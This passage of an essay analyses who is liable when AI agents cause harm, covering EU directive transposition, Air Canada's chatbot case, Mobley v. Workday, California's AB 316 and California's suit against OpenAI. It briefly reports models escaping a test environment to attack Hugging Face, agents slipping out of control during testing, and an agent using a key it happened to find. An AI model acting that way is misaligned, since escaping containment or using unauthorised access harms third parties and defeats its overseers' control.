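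Each member state also has to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to finish in the autumn. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they would have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

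The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland won't let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, and both Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. Suing over the same faulty agent could therefore be easier in Finland than in Germany.

### Air Canada, Workday and AB 316

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told the customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a rejection of the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own statements.

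The case supports holding a company liable when its chatbot misinforms a customer, though it is often taken to mean more broadly that deployers are liable for their AI. It was decided by a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The company that built the chatbot wasn't a party, so the tribunal never considered whether that company should share the cost.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, rather than the employers that used it, claiming discrimination based on race, age and disability. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with such employers and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after applying. Workday replied that the employers made the hiring decisions.

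In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. She reasoned that selling a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by an employer's own criteria doesn't make a company an agent, but Workday's software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. In May 2025 she let the age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

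This theory could matter a lot to vendors, because the more judgement their software exercises, the harder it is to describe it as the customer's tool. It may not extend to refunds, though, because US discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents, while a shop that loses money to false claims would normally have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the refund agent harmed a customer in California, neither Anthropic, the vendor nor the shop could use that defence. Each could still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that another company was more at fault.

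Foreseeability may become the main point of dispute, and it is getting harder for companies to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions by agents a known danger, even if nobody can predict exactly what a particular agent will do. On this view, a vendor of coding agents could hardly claim after the PocketOS incident that nobody could have expected an agent to use a key it happened to find.

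US companies also dispute whether AI is a product. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and has argued in federal court in California that ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service" and not a tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). If courts accept this argument, people harmed by a chatbot or agent in the US will find it harder to use product liability law against its developer. In Europe, the new directive covers software even when customers use it as an online service.

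### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the cyberattack on Hugging Face, in which models under evaluation left their test environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, with their safeguards removed, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

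According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a large number of people. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that not all of the 80-plus incidents are confirmed cyberattacks.

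OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The similar incidents that Anthropic and AISI disclosed support his point. But his reply is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, not on what its competitors did.

California is asking the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million readers of a misleading statement as a violation,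 they would total $5 billion. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than penalties of either size.

As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the claims. A ruling could affect the rest of the supply chain by clarifying whether a developer is liable to third parties harmed by its agents, and whether misleading safety statements are unlawful. Buyers rely on safety statements in system cards. If the parties settle, the court may decide neither question. A ruling would not directly resolve how to divide liability between a developer, a vendor and a buyer, because OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and chose the controls itself.

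### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The best argument for holding developers liable is that they can fix some problems far more cheaply than their customers can. Suppose a weakness in a model costs each of 10,000 shops $500 a year, or $5 million in total, and the developer could remove it for $2 million. No single shop would spend $2 million to save $500, and most wouldn't know how to fix the weakness. If the developer had to pay for the losses, it would have a reason to fix the model. One large claim might also bankrupt a shop, while the developer could spread the cost of any remaining failures over all its customers.

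Developers also know things that deployers don't. Reed and colleagues, who want suppliers to share responsibility, cite the argument that it makes sense to hold a company accountable only if it both knows about a risk and can control it. A deployer that doesn't know the model's weaknesses doesn't meet the first condition. Reed and colleagues received research funding from Microsoft, which sells AI to many such deployers and might be expected to prefer that its customers bear the risk, so their position goes against their funder's interest.

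The argument for holding deployers liable is that they decide what the agent is for and what it can access. If Anthropic had to pay for every bad refund, shops would have less reason to limit what their agents can do, and Anthropic might forbid its customers from using the model for anything involving money. Deployer liability is also simpler for claimants. Moffatt knew he had dealt with Air Canada and didn't have to find out who had built its chatbot.

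Holding deployers strictly liable could go too far, however. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies might stop using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Because Blycha and colleagues propose a registry linking each agent to a responsible person, they have a reason to stress this problem, but a small company that can't test a model or buy insurance would still face it.

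Rules that make deployers responsible can have sensible exceptions. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracts that makes a company responsible for its system's transactions unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The company would be responsible for an ordinary $40 refund, but not for $4,000 that a customer talked the agent into paying for a mug.

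When an AI agent harms outsiders, the stronger case is for letting the victim claim from the deployer first, and the deployer then recover the money from the vendor or developer if their part of the system failed. A victim like Moffatt would have someone to sue, and developers would still have a reason to fix their models. To prove where the fault lay, the deployer would need the vendor's logs and the developer's test results. It would also need a contract that leaves it a claim worth pursuing. Otherwise the deployer could rarely use its right to recover the money, and the company that knows least about the model would keep paying for the model's errors.
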